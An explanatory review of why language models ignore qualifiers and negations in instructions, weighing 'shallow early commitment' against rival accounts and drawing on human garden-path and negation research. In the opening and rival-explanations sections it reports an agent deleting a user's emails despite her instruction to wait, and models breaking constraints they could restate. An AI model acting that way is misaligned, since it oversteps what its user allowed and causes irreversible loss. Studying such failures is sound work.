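# Shallow early commitment as an explanation for ignored qualifiers and negations in instructions

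## What does the explanation claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions and carry out instructions. These models sometimes act as though a qualifier in an instruction were absent. A qualifier is a word or clause that limits or reverses an instruction, using terms such as "not", "except", "unless" or "only if". For example, a user writes "Email the summary to the whole team, unless it mentions the merger," and the model emails the whole team a summary that mentions the merger.

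One proposed explanation, shallow early commitment, is that the model forms a rough reading, such as "email the summary to everyone", from the first words and gives too little weight to the later words that should change it. Research on human reading shows that people similarly sometimes keep their first reading of a garden-path sentence, whose beginning suggests a reading that its ending rules out. Some psychologists hold that readers often build partial or inaccurate representations that suffice for the task at hand, a view they call good-enough processing.

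The cause can't be identified from the failure alone. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a user of the AI agent OpenClaw, asked it to suggest which emails she might archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her inbox. According to her account (reproduced in Willison 2026), the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. From the outside this looks just like the merger case, but after compaction the qualifier was no longer there for the agent to read, early or late.

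The explanation combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. First, the model settles on a reading before it has used all the relevant words, which is the "early commitment". Second, this reading is a gist, a rough representation of what the text is about, without its exact wording or logical structure. Third, later words do not change this reading enough.

Early commitment and shallow reading can occur separately. Up to the comma, "Email the summary to the whole team" is an unconditional order, and a model that reads it that way has read it correctly. If that exact reading survives the "unless" clause, the commitment is early but not shallow. A reading is shallow but not early if the model takes in the entire sentence and retains only that it concerns emailing, a summary, a team and a merger, with no record of how the merger bears on the emailing. *RuleWeaver*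 (2026), a test of reasoning from long sets of rules, reports a failure of this sort. A model found the relevant facts about unpaid fees but reversed the effect of an exception to the rule on interest, so it had plainly not skipped the exception. An early, shallow reading does no harm if the later words correct it, so a rough first guess is weak evidence for the explanation unless the guess is also shown to survive and affect the answer.

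### How a model reads an instruction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then processes the tokens through a series of steps called layers; a small open model such as Qwen2.5-7B has 28. At each layer, the model computes a state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. An operation called attention mixes information from other tokens' states into each token's own, using weights that the model computes anew for each text. In most current chat models, attention is causal, meaning that each token can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

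Write h(i, l) for the state of token i at layer l. Causal attention means that

h(i, l) = F( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) ),

where F stands for the computation that layer l performs. No token to the right of i appears in the formula. Tracing the states back to the bottom layer gives the same result at every step, so the state of a token depends on that token and the ones before it, and on nothing else.

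In the merger example, the model therefore computes the states of "Email the summary to the whole team" without information from "unless". Those states would be the same if the sentence continued with "and copy the board" instead. The model also doesn't recompute them when it reaches "unless". *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) explains that later tokens can only read earlier states and "cannot retroactively update" them.

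Commercial services depend on this property. A provider can store its computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when a user adds text at the end, because the new text cannot change that computation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for developers lists the price of this reuse as a tenth of the normal input price or less. A change at the start, however, "recomputes everything after it", according to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for its coding agent.

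Causal attention guarantees that the early states lack the qualifier, but this doesn't mean the model will ignore it. The states of "unless" and "merger" can draw on the order that precedes them. The state of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, can combine the order, the condition and the text of the summary. An unconditional reading of the order remains in the context, and later tokens can use it. Experiments are needed to determine whether they rely on it, and how heavily.

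Ok and Lee's experiment shows that the effect can be large. They gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, placing the passage either before the question and options or after them. Accuracy was more than 14 percentage points lower with the passage at the end, even though the last token could still attend to everything. With that order, deleting the passage entirely left accuracy about the same. The states computed for the options contained nothing from the passage when it came last, and the models failed to make up for this at the final step. However, the late material in these reading-comprehension questions was evidence to use, whereas a trailing "unless" limits an instruction already given.

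### Three meanings of "early"

Studies of commitment use "early" in three senses. The argument from causal attention concerns commitment early in the text, where the model forms an interpretation from the opening words before it reaches the qualifier.

Commitment can also come early in the layers, meaning that at a single position, usually the last token of the prompt, the model leans towards its eventual answer after only a few layers. The whole instruction, including "unless", is available at that position even at the first layer, but the first layers have done little processing of it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, translated the intermediate states of four open models into the words that each layer would predict if the computation stopped there. At the first layer of one of them, Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses came from the ten most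 common tokens in English text, against about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those common-token guesses. These early guesses are weak evidence for commitment of any kind, because most do not last and they mostly reflect word frequency, which is much cruder than the gist of an instruction.

In the remaining sense, "early" means early in the answer. The model has read the full prompt and is writing, perhaps reasoning step by step, and its answer may be fixed well before it states one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the commitment point as the first position at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a set margin and does not switch afterwards. With a small model and simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, this point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. *Drop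 the Act* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It cuts the reasoning off after each step, forces an answer, and records the first step at which the forced answer is correct. This would work poorly for ignored qualifiers, because a model that ends up wrong may never give a correct forced answer and would then count as uncommitted. Zhang and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it tracks the model's eventual answer, whether right or wrong.

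A model could commit early in one of these senses and late in another. Suppose it reaches the end of the merger instruction undecided, then opens its reply with "Sending it now" and spends three sentences justifying that. It has committed early in the answer, but the opening words of the prompt need not have had any special influence. Or suppose the model correctly leans towards holding the email back through most of its layers, then switches to sending it in the last few. Early commitment in the layers cannot explain that failure, so finding that errors arise in the last layers would count against that version of the explanation.

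### Qualifiers before and after what they qualify

In "Do not mention the merger", the negation comes first, so the states the model computes for "mention" and "merger" can include it. The text never presents "mention the merger" as an unqualified order. If the model mentions the merger anyway, commitment early in the text cannot by itself be the reason.

Failures of this sort are common. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B not to use a particular word, then asked a question to which that word was the natural answer. The model still used the word in 5% of samples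 when it was an unlikely answer and in 44% when it was a very likely one. The prohibition came before the question, so if such results support shallow early commitment, "early" must mean something other than early in the text.

The explanation fits best where the qualifier follows what it qualifies, as in "Email the summary to the whole team, unless…" or "Invite everyone except Dana", where "except Dana" narrows the earlier word "everyone". Models do make mistakes on rules with trailing exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 scenarios wrong under an invented spacecraft statute, and it failed all ten further attempts at each of the seven. Most of those failures had disappeared by April. The three work for Aethis, a company that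 sells a rule engine as an alternative to relying on models for such rules. Their rules also stack exceptions several levels deep, and this nesting may have mattered more than the position of the exceptions.

Moving the "unless" clause to the front, which English usually allows, gives a cleaner comparison. "Unless it mentions the merger, email the summary to the whole team" sets the same condition as the original, but the model now processes the whole condition before the command.

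### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Four other explanations compete with early commitment.

The model may process the qualifier but then, in the later layers, override it with a strong prior answer, meaning the more familiar answer it would give if the qualifier were not there. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. When asked for journal articles only, GPT-5.2 without reasoning broke the restriction in 74.8% of cases, mostly by citing well-known conference papers.

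The qualifier may influence the answer without determining it. It would then make the model less likely to send the email, when it should rule that out. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that inserting a negation shifted six models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but the models preferred the correct one of two answers only about half the time. That result fits this explanation and the explanation that the model has a strong prior answer equally well.

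A model may understand a qualifier and still not obey it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) repeatedly pressed seven models to improve a research proposal. When asked, the models restated the proposal's constraints with 97% accuracy, but most of them often wrote proposals that stretched or broke those constraints.

Alternatively, the qualifier may have dropped out of the context, as Yue's did. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated her case. Their agent never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the constraint. Compaction may be especially likely to drop qualifiers. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped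 instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and counting failures. They can move the qualifier to the front, or give the prompt twice so that the second "Email the summary" comes after the first "unless" and its states can include the condition. They can weaken the prior answer by choosing a request the model would be less inclined to fulfil even without the qualifier. They can also use activation patching, which replaces a state with one computed from a different input to test what that state causes. Here they would replace the early states for "email the summary to the whole team" with those from the version with "unless" at the front.

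| Explanation | Move the qualifier to the front | Repeat the prompt | Weaken the prior answer | Replace early states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment in the text | Far fewer failures | Fewer failures | Little change | Far fewer failures |
| Strong prior answer wins late | Little change | Little change | Far fewer failures | Little change |
| Qualifier adds weight without control | Small change | Somewhat fewer failures | Fewer failures | Small change |
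| Understood but not obeyed | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures only if the prior answer is what competes with the rule | Little change |
| Dropped out of the context | Helps only if the new position survives | Helps only if a copy survives | Fewer bad outcomes, though the qualifier still has no effect | Helps only by bringing the lost condition back |

Counting failures properly requires a paired test, in which the model gets the same request with and without the qualifier. For a conditional instruction, the test should also use one summary that mentions the merger and one that doesn't. A model that follows the instruction sends the email in three of the four combinations. One that ignores the qualifier sends it in all four, and one that reverses the exception withholds it when the qualifier is present and the summary doesn't mention the merger. A model that never sends anything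 would get full marks if the test included only the qualified request with the summary that mentions the merger.

Some of these changes separate the explanations better than others. Repetition separates them poorly because it helps with much besides qualifiers. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found significant gains in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and no significant losses. In the merger example, the first reading and the prior answer are both to send the email, so weakening the prior answer may also change the first reading. An arbitrary instruction such as "Write the number 4, unless the text mentions a river" avoids this overlap. We wouldn't expect a model to favour the number 4 before reading the instruction, so a failure there would owe little to the prior answer.

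Replacing early states, known as patching, comes closest to a direct test. Ok and Lee did this with their multiple-choice options, substituting states computed after the passage, and recovered 6 of the roughly 15 points lost. But states taken from a sentence that starts with "unless" both lack the unconditional reading and carry information about the condition, so either difference could explain an improvement. Ding (2026) had a similar problem in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, a patching study of garden-path sentences, and used a second set of sentences to estimate and subtract the information that patching added. A patching study of instructions would need the same kind of control.

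Published studies mostly test these claims one at a time. Ding tests whether an abandoned reading persists, using sentences that are not instructions. Yoon and colleagues and Rana examine negations that come before what they negate. Leviathan and colleagues repeat whole prompts without singling out qualifiers. Zhang and colleagues measure when commitment happens, using arithmetic questions that contain no qualifiers. The evidence on timing, content and revision comes from different sentences and tasks, and often from different models.

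## Do people keep a first reading after the sentence rules it out?

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments with garden-path sentences. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers interpret a sentence as its words arrive, so when they reach "the deer", they usually take it as the object of "hunted", meaning that the man is hunting the deer. Theories predict this mistake for different reasons. Some attribute it to a preference for attaching new words to the current clause. Others attribute it to experience, since people often use "hunt" with an object and the sentence has no comma after "hunted" to mark the end of the clause.

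The first reading fails at "ran", which needs a subject, because the only candidate, "the deer", is already the object of "hunted". To repair the reading fully, the reader has to make "the deer" the subject of "ran", remove it as the object of "hunted", and reinterpret "hunted" as having no object, so that the man is hunting something unnamed. But the first change alone is enough to get past "ran". A reader who makes only that change believes both that the deer ran into the woods and that the man was hunting it.

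Most researchers used to treat repair as all or nothing, with the reader either reaching the correct structure or failing to understand the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested for partial repair by asking people who had just read a garden-path sentence, "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, so "yes" counted as an error.

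### How often people answer "yes"

In the first experiment, 36 students at Michigan State University saw the sentences one word at a time at a fixed rate. In a second experiment, another 36 saw each sentence whole, with instructions not to reread it, and pressed a button when they finished. Each student read 42 test sentences mixed with 92 others and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

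The test sentences varied in two ways. Some had a short ambiguous phrase, "the deer", while others had a long one, "the deer that was brown and graceful", which kept readers in the wrong interpretation for longer. The ending either suited a hunt ("ran into the woods") or made one unlikely ("paced in the zoo"). Control sentences gave the hunter something else to hunt, as in "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", so that readers had no reason to take the deer as the object of "hunted".

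| Sentence | Wrong "yes", word by word | Wrong "yes", whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deer runs into the woods, short phrase | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Deer runs into the woods, long phrase | 51.2% | 43.7% |
| Deer paces in the zoo, short phrase | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Deer paces in the zoo, long phrase | 43.7% | 31.4% |
| Control with the pheasant, short phrase | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| Control with the pheasant, long phrase | 31.0% | 16.3% |

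For the garden-path sentences about the woods, people were about as confident in their wrong "yes" answers (averages of 3.21 to 3.25) as in their correct "no" answers (3.10 to 3.36), so they weren't guessing.

The zoo sentences show that readers do use late words. "Paced in the zoo" comes after the misleading phrase, and when that phrase was short, this ending reduced errors to about the level of the control. Readers gave up the first reading more readily when later words made it implausible than when only the grammar ruled it out. A qualifier like "unless it mentions the merger" may therefore fail to displace the first reading, because it changes the instruction only through its logic and doesn't make emailing the team seem unlikely.

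### A lingering reading or a sensible guess?

If a sentence says a man is hunting and mentions a deer, a reader might reasonably infer that he is hunting the deer, even without a garden path. Christianson and colleagues therefore also used verbs such as "dressed" and "bathed", which describe something people do to themselves when no object follows. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", the correct structure means that Anna dressed herself, which rules out the inference that she dressed the baby.

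Sixteen students read longer versions of such sentences with and without a comma after the first verb. The comma prevents the garden path without changing a word. It reduced wrong "yes" answers from 57.3% to 11.5% for verbs like "dressed" and from 71.9% to 41.7% for verbs like "hunted". Another 16 students read versions with the clauses in either order. Putting the main clause first, as in "The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed", also avoids the garden path. It reduced errors from 65.6% to 12.5% for verbs like "dressed" and from 75.0% to 49.0% for verbs like "hunted".

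More than half of the wrong answers about hunting could therefore come from ordinary inference, so the deer sentence is a worse example than its fame suggests. The sentences about dressing are much better examples. The comma doesn't change what people know about mothers and babies, so a strong expectation about what usually happens cannot by itself explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

In a further experiment, 24 students answered questions about both halves of garden-path sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". In 62.1% of cases, they wrongly said that Harry chewed the steak. They made errors on "Did the steak fall to the floor?" in only 11.7% of cases, so they had plainly found a subject for "fell".

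The same experiment gives the best evidence that readers make more errors the longer they hold the wrong reading. When the noun came early, as in "the steak that was brown and juicy", 73.3% of answers about chewing were wrong, compared with 50.8% when it came late, as in "the brown and juicy steak". Readers assign the steak its role when they reach the noun, so an early noun commits them earlier in the text and for longer before they reach "fell". When the clauses were reversed, which removed the garden path, the position of the noun made a difference of only about three points.

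### The right structure and the wrong reading together

A wrong first reading could persist because the reader never builds the right structure, or because the reader builds it without discarding the first reading. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) distinguished these possibilities by tracking readers' eye movements.

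In their first experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself…". By the rules of English, "himself" here has to refer to the subject of its own clause, which is David's father. In half of the sentences "mother" replaced "father", so "himself" no longer fitted. Readers should slow down at this mismatch only if they have already properly repaired their first reading and made "David's mother" the subject of "grew" and "gave". The mismatch did slow them, by 120 milliseconds after a garden path and by 118 when a comma had prevented one, measured from the first look at "himself" until the eyes moved past it, including any looks back. So readers seem to have built the right structure within a few words of "grew", which rules out the first reading.

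The second experiment tested whether the first reading persisted into the next sentence. Twenty-eight adults read sentences such as "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on…", and then read that Frank had finished drying himself off, which fits only the correct reading. Their first pass over "himself off" took 341 milliseconds after the garden-path sentence and 301 after a version with a comma after "dried off". When "grass" replaced "truck", the difference disappeared (310 against 316), presumably because people don't usually dry off grass, so readers gave up the first reading more easily.

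Slattery and colleagues conclude that readers quickly build the correct structure but fail to discard the earlier one. The evidence that the earlier structure persists is thinner, consisting of a 40-millisecond delay in one of three measures of reading time. Still, the researchers had reason to expect the delay in that measure. Readers who had kept only the wrong interpretation should have needed to go back to the first sentence, but the measure that includes looking back showed no reliable difference.

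According to Slattery and colleagues, Van Gompel and colleagues (2006) found that the structure of a mistaken first analysis primed people to use the same structure in sentences they produced later. For the deer sentence, that structure is a verb with an object. Van Gompel and colleagues left open whether readers had repaired the analysis incompletely or had kept a memory of the one they abandoned. Either could explain the priming, but only an incomplete repair would mean that the reader still believes the first reading.

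### The good-enough theory

Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002 that partial understanding of this kind is normal. According to Ferreira and Patson's *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (2007), people build representations of a sentence's structure and meaning that are adequate for the task at hand but may lack detail, be incomplete or contain errors.

How fully a listener needs to understand a sentence depends on the task. Usually the listener needs to give a suitable reply, and sometimes only to carry out an action or nod politely. If it doesn't matter who has the binoculars in "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars", the listener may never decide. Swets and colleagues (2008) found that the task also affected reading times. People read ambiguous sentences faster than unambiguous ones when they expected superficial questions, but not when they expected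 questions about the ambiguity.

People don't understand everything fully because doing so takes effort. Ferreira and Patson propose that readers use quick rules of thumb, build the simplest structure they can, and revise it only when it fails, changing as little as needed. In conversation there is often no time for more, because the next words are already arriving. They add that the result is usually correct, and that even people who misread a garden-path sentence get "more of the sentence right than wrong".

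Good-enough processing is broader than early commitment. A listener who never decides who has the binoculars hasn't committed to either reading. The Moses question, which Erickson and Mattson studied in 1981, also involves no early commitment. Asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the man in the story was Noah. They have understood enough to identify the story but haven't checked the name against it. No later word in the question corrects a first reading, so the error shows only a shallow grasp of a word's meaning.

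Misread passives look closer to early commitment. Ferreira (2003) played people sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked them to name who did the action or who was acted on. Cutter, Paterson and Filik report in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough* that accuracy over three experiments was about 96% when the doer came first, as in "The man bit the dog". When the doer came second, accuracy was about 86% for plausible sentences and about 72% for implausible ones. Ferreira proposed that listeners use two rules of thumb. They treat the first noun as the doer, and they prefer the meaning that fits what usually happens. People had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", a form less common than the passive, so the rarity of the construction didn't cause the errors.

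If that explanation is right, readers sometimes keep the interpretation they began at the first noun, even though words such as "was" and "by" rule it out. This would resemble an ignored qualifier more closely than the deer sentence does, because a passive sentence contains no clash that forces the reader to stop and reinterpret it.

### Errors in reading and errors in answering

Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson (2004) suggested that the question itself may cause the garden-path errors, because "Did the man hunt the deer?" expresses the abandoned reading and might bring it back. Ferreira and Lowder (2016), in *Prediction, Information Structure, and Good-Enough Language Processing*, reply that readers of the control sentences answered the same question and made fewer errors. The question is therefore not sufficient on its own, but it might still revive a fading trace of the first reading that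 only garden-path readers have.

Tests that don't ask about the misreading give a better answer. Ferreira and Lowder describe work by Patson and colleagues (2009), who asked people to recall or paraphrase sentences. People reported that Anna had bathed the baby, but only after reading the garden-path version. Slattery and colleagues' second experiment also avoids suggesting the misreading, because the sentence about Frank drying himself off never mentions drying the truck.

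Garden-path sentences may instead be so hard that people get everything about them wrong. Chromý (2022) found that Czech speakers also made more errors after such sentences on questions unrelated to any reading the sentence had invited. In English, however, some questions were affected much more than others. Christianson and colleagues' students made errors about the steak's fall only 4.6 points more often after garden-path sentences than after reordered ones, while the comma had a much larger effect on errors about who Anna dressed.

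The evidence from passives has held up less well. Bader and Meng (2018) and Meng and Bader (2021) argue that people read these sentences correctly but make mistakes when they search their memory for an answer. To name the doer, a person may rely on cues such as where doers normally appear in a sentence, and in a passive those cues point to the wrong noun. Bader and Meng asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were plausible. Anyone who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as saying that the dog bit the man should have judged it plausible. But people judged all types of sentence accurately, including the implausible ones with reversed order.

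The size of the effect also depends on the question. Gibson and colleagues (2013) asked ordinary comprehension questions about implausible sentences, such as whether the girl had kicked something. Cutter and colleagues report that people misinterpreted passive sentences only 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points more often than active ones, a far smaller difference than in Ferreira's task.

Cutter and colleagues then tested for misreadings without asking readers about them. They had 60 younger and 60 older adults read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by a sentence in which either the king or the peasant rode home. If people sometimes take the first noun as the doer, they should sometimes believe that the king survived, so his ride home should slow them less than it does after "It was the peasant that executed the king". Instead, readers took about 1,140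 milliseconds over the last words of the second sentence when the king rode home, whichever word order they had seen, and 1,010 to 1,030 when the peasant did. The data favoured the absence of a carried-over misreading by more than 20 to 1.

This result is strong evidence against explaining misread passives by early commitment. It doesn't apply directly to garden paths, since Slattery and colleagues used a similar method and did find a delay in the following sentence. But their experiment was smaller, and a large replication of the second-sentence test would provide better evidence about human readers than another study with yes-or-no questions.

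### Can the theory say when processing will be shallow?

A defender of good-enough processing could answer Bader and Meng that judging plausibility requires careful reading. That reply is weaker against Cutter and colleagues, who asked no questions after the implausible sentences. It also risks making the theory unfalsifiable, because no result could count against it if defenders always attribute accurate readings to tasks that require careful reading and errors to tasks that don't. To make predictions, they have to specify in advance which tasks, and which parts of a sentence, people will process shallowly.

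Ferreira and Lowder offer one such statement, proposing that people process information they already have, or that the sentence presents as background, in a good-enough way and focus their effort on what is new. Subordinate clauses usually carry background, and people misread the subordinate clause "While Anna bathed". The proposal fits the pattern, but they acknowledge that the garden-path experiments presented sentences without a surrounding story, so nothing in them was clearly old or new to the reader.

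Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, go further and put the trade-off between accuracy and effort into mathematics. Write x for the words on the page, w for a possible interpretation, and t for the time spent processing. The probability that the reader settles on w is

p(w | x) ∝ p₀(w) · exp(−λ t d(w, x)).

Here p₀(w) is how likely the interpretation seemed before the reader took in the words, d(w, x) measures how far it departs from them, and the constant λ sets how fast the evidence builds up. At t = 0, only expectation counts. As t grows, departures from the words count more heavily against an interpretation, until the accurate one is the most likely.

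In Li and Futrell's model, a reader of "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote" favours "anecdote" after a little processing, because it is both likely and similar in form, and only later settles on "antidote". They measure depth of processing by how far the words have moved the reader from the initial expectations, and they assume that readers move on when depth stops increasing quickly enough. Depth can increase in two bursts with a lull between them, so a reader may move on during the lull and keep the wrong interpretation.

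Li and Futrell compared the model with reading times from 2,000 people on three kinds of garden-path sentence. The model correctly ranked how much each kind slowed readers down, whereas a measure of how unexpected the sentences were got the order wrong. This partly answers the charge of looseness, but the simulation predicts only delays, not how often people answer wrongly. The modellers also chose the number that sets when a reader moves on, while in the good-enough theory the task is supposed to determine it.

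The model also implies that more time should reduce errors, but Christianson and colleagues' first two experiments only partly support this. Students who read whole sentences at their own pace made fewer errors than those who saw one word at a time. But the gap between the sentences about the woods and the control sentences was almost the same, 23 points against 21. Extra time seems to have helped with reading in general but hardly at all with giving up the first reading.

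### Readers who correct a probable mistake

On the noisy-channel account, some apparent misreadings are sensible corrections, because speakers make slips, writers drop words, and readers misperceive text. Ferreira and Patson give the example of someone who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar". A good listener recovers the intended meaning rather than the literal one.

The account treats this as an application of Bayes' rule. The probability of an intended sentence w, given the perceived words x, is proportional to

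P(w) · P(x | w),

that is, to how likely someone is to mean w, multiplied by how likely w is to come out as x after an error. Li and Futrell show that this is a special case of their own formula, with the processing time fixed and the distance d defined by the probability of each error.

On this account, readers of the deer sentence suspect a missing word. Adding only "it" gives "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer. Answering "yes" would then be a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. This also explains why readers make fewer errors when the deer is in a zoo, since few writers would mean that someone hunted it there. Slattery and colleagues accept that a model of this kind (Levy and colleagues, 2009) could in principle explain the delay in their second sentences, although it covers only single sentences so far and has no rule for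 how doubt fades over time.

Other results fit the noisy-channel account less well. Adding a missing "it" would make the first reading fit either version of the steak sentence, and chewing steak is equally likely in both, yet errors rose by more than 20 points when readers met the noun early. To explain this, the account would need an extra assumption, perhaps that a longer phrase leaves people less sure of the exact words. Slattery and colleagues' results with "himself" also don't suggest that readers often supplied a missing pronoun. If readers had silently added "he" after "the bank manager telephoned David's mother", "himself" would have had a suitable subject and the mismatch effect would have been smaller, but it was as large as it was with a comma.

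A reader who misinterprets an instruction may have committed early and given the later words too little weight, or may have weighed every word and concluded that one was a mistake, as a noisy-channel reader would. In Fillenbaum's studies from the 1970s, people paraphrased "Don't print that or I won't sue you" as a threat to sue if the other person did print it. They may have treated "won't" as a slip, though people also find negation difficult in itself.

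### Late corrections in spoken instructions

A garden-path sentence, unlike a qualified instruction, forces readers to revise their first reading at least partly. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," a reader who takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted" is left with no subject for "ran." "Email the summary to the whole team" is already complete before "unless" arrives, and the new clause fits it grammatically, so a reader who keeps the first reading gets no signal that anything is wrong.

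Spoken corrections are a closer comparison, since they change an instruction that the listener has already begun to interpret. Ferreira and Patson describe an experiment by Bailey (2004) in which people moved toy animals in response to requests such as "Hop the shark er the frog two spaces to the left." Their eyes stayed on the shark long after the correction, so the abandoned instruction was still affecting them, but they very rarely picked the shark up. It helped that the experimenters had told them beforehand that only frogs could hop. Even so, the result shows that an old reading can persist without the person acting on it.

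The human evidence therefore supports partial repair rather than a failure to register the later words. Readers who thought that Harry chewed the steak also knew that it fell to the floor, which they could only have learned from the end of the sentence. Someone making the same error with the merger email would notice the condition and still believe that everyone should receive the summary. Asking them to repeat the condition wouldn't reveal this, since a person who understood the instruction and chose to disobey could repeat it too. Asking who should receive a summary that does mention the merger would be more telling, because someone who has only partly repaired the first reading will answer "the whole team" with some confidence.

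## When do people take a negation into account, and what happens when negations are nested?

Readers of a garden-path sentence have to give up an interpretation they supplied themselves, whereas a negated sentence states the content it negates. For example, "A robin is not a tree" contains every word of "A robin is a tree". In English, "not" usually comes before the words it negates, so readers could apply it as soon as they read those words, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether they do.

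Much of the evidence comes from the N400, a dip in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Every content word produces one, and less expected words produce larger ones. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, report that its size rises with the word's surprisal,

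surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words).

A word with a one-in-two chance of appearing has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10. The N400 reflects truth only indirectly. According to *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension*, false words tend to produce larger N400s because people use what they know about the world to predict the next word.

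In 1983, Fischler and colleagues measured readers' N400 responses to the last words of "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree", and of the same sentences with "not" added. "Tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" with or without the "not". If readers had already applied the "not", "bird" should have been the surprising word, because it makes the negated sentence false. *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of negation, reports that they had less than a second to judge whether each sentence was true. People in such experiments still answer correctly well above chance, so they must use the negation before they respond.

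### Two steps or one?

A common explanation is that people understand a negated sentence in two steps, first representing what is being negated and then negating it. Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues (2008), in *Event-related Potential Correlates of Negation in a Sentence–Picture Verification Paradigm*, favour a version in which readers mentally simulate both situations, so that a reader of "The door is not closed" imagines a closed door and then an open one. Earlier experiments by Kaup and colleagues had found that people who read this sentence processed a picture of an open door more easily than one of a closed door, but only after a delay of about a second.

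To test when readers take a negation into account, Lüdtke and colleagues had German-speaking students read sentences such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost", one word at a time. After 250 or 1,500 milliseconds, the students saw a picture of a tower with either a ghost or something else, such as a lion, in front of it. They then judged whether the sentence was true of the picture. The researchers analysed data from 16 of them.

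| Sentence and picture | Picture after 250 ms | Picture after 1,500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| "A ghost", ghost shown (true) | 676 ms, 1.4% errors | 660 ms, 3.4% errors |
| "A ghost", lion shown (false) | 817 ms, 4.9% errors | 761 ms, 5.2% errors |
| "No ghost", lion shown (true) | 961 ms, 10.4% errors | 812 ms, 6.0% errors |
| "No ghost", ghost shown (false) | 877 ms, 7.1% errors | 766 ms, 5.3% errors |

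After the short delay, the N400 to the picture depended only on whether the sentence had mentioned the object. A ghost produced a smaller N400 than a lion even when the sentence meant that there was no ghost. The negation affected the brain's response only later, from about 550 milliseconds after the picture appeared. When the students had 1,500 milliseconds to prepare, both the negation and the truth of the sentence affected the N400 itself.

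The students noticed the word "no" as they read. "Ghost" produced a more negative voltage after "no" than after "a", starting about 250 milliseconds after the noun appeared. Lüdtke and colleagues interpret this as extra processing, perhaps because readers had to remember that the sentence was negative. On the two-step account, people notice a negation at once and work it into the meaning later. They usually succeed, since even the hardest condition produced about 90% correct answers. The higher error rate after the short delay suggests that people who have to respond early sometimes rely on the affirmed content.

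Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the sentences in earlier experiments were the problem. People normally deny things that someone might otherwise believe, and nobody thinks that a robin is a tree. The researchers wrote true and false sentences with and without negation, and 30 students rated how natural each would be in conversation. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" is natural to say, whereas "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is true but pointless. On a scale from 1 to 5, true negated sentences like the one about diving averaged 3.90, and those like the one about vests averaged 1.93.

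Another group of students read the sentences silently, without having to judge them, and 24 provided usable recordings. In natural negated sentences, false words produced larger N400s than true ones, as they did in affirmative sentences. "Safe" was therefore harder to process than the true word after "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very". In the pointless negated sentences, true and false words produced similar N400s. Nieuwland and Kuperberg conclude that readers can use a negation immediately when it serves a purpose, though they accept that processing may sometimes take two stages.

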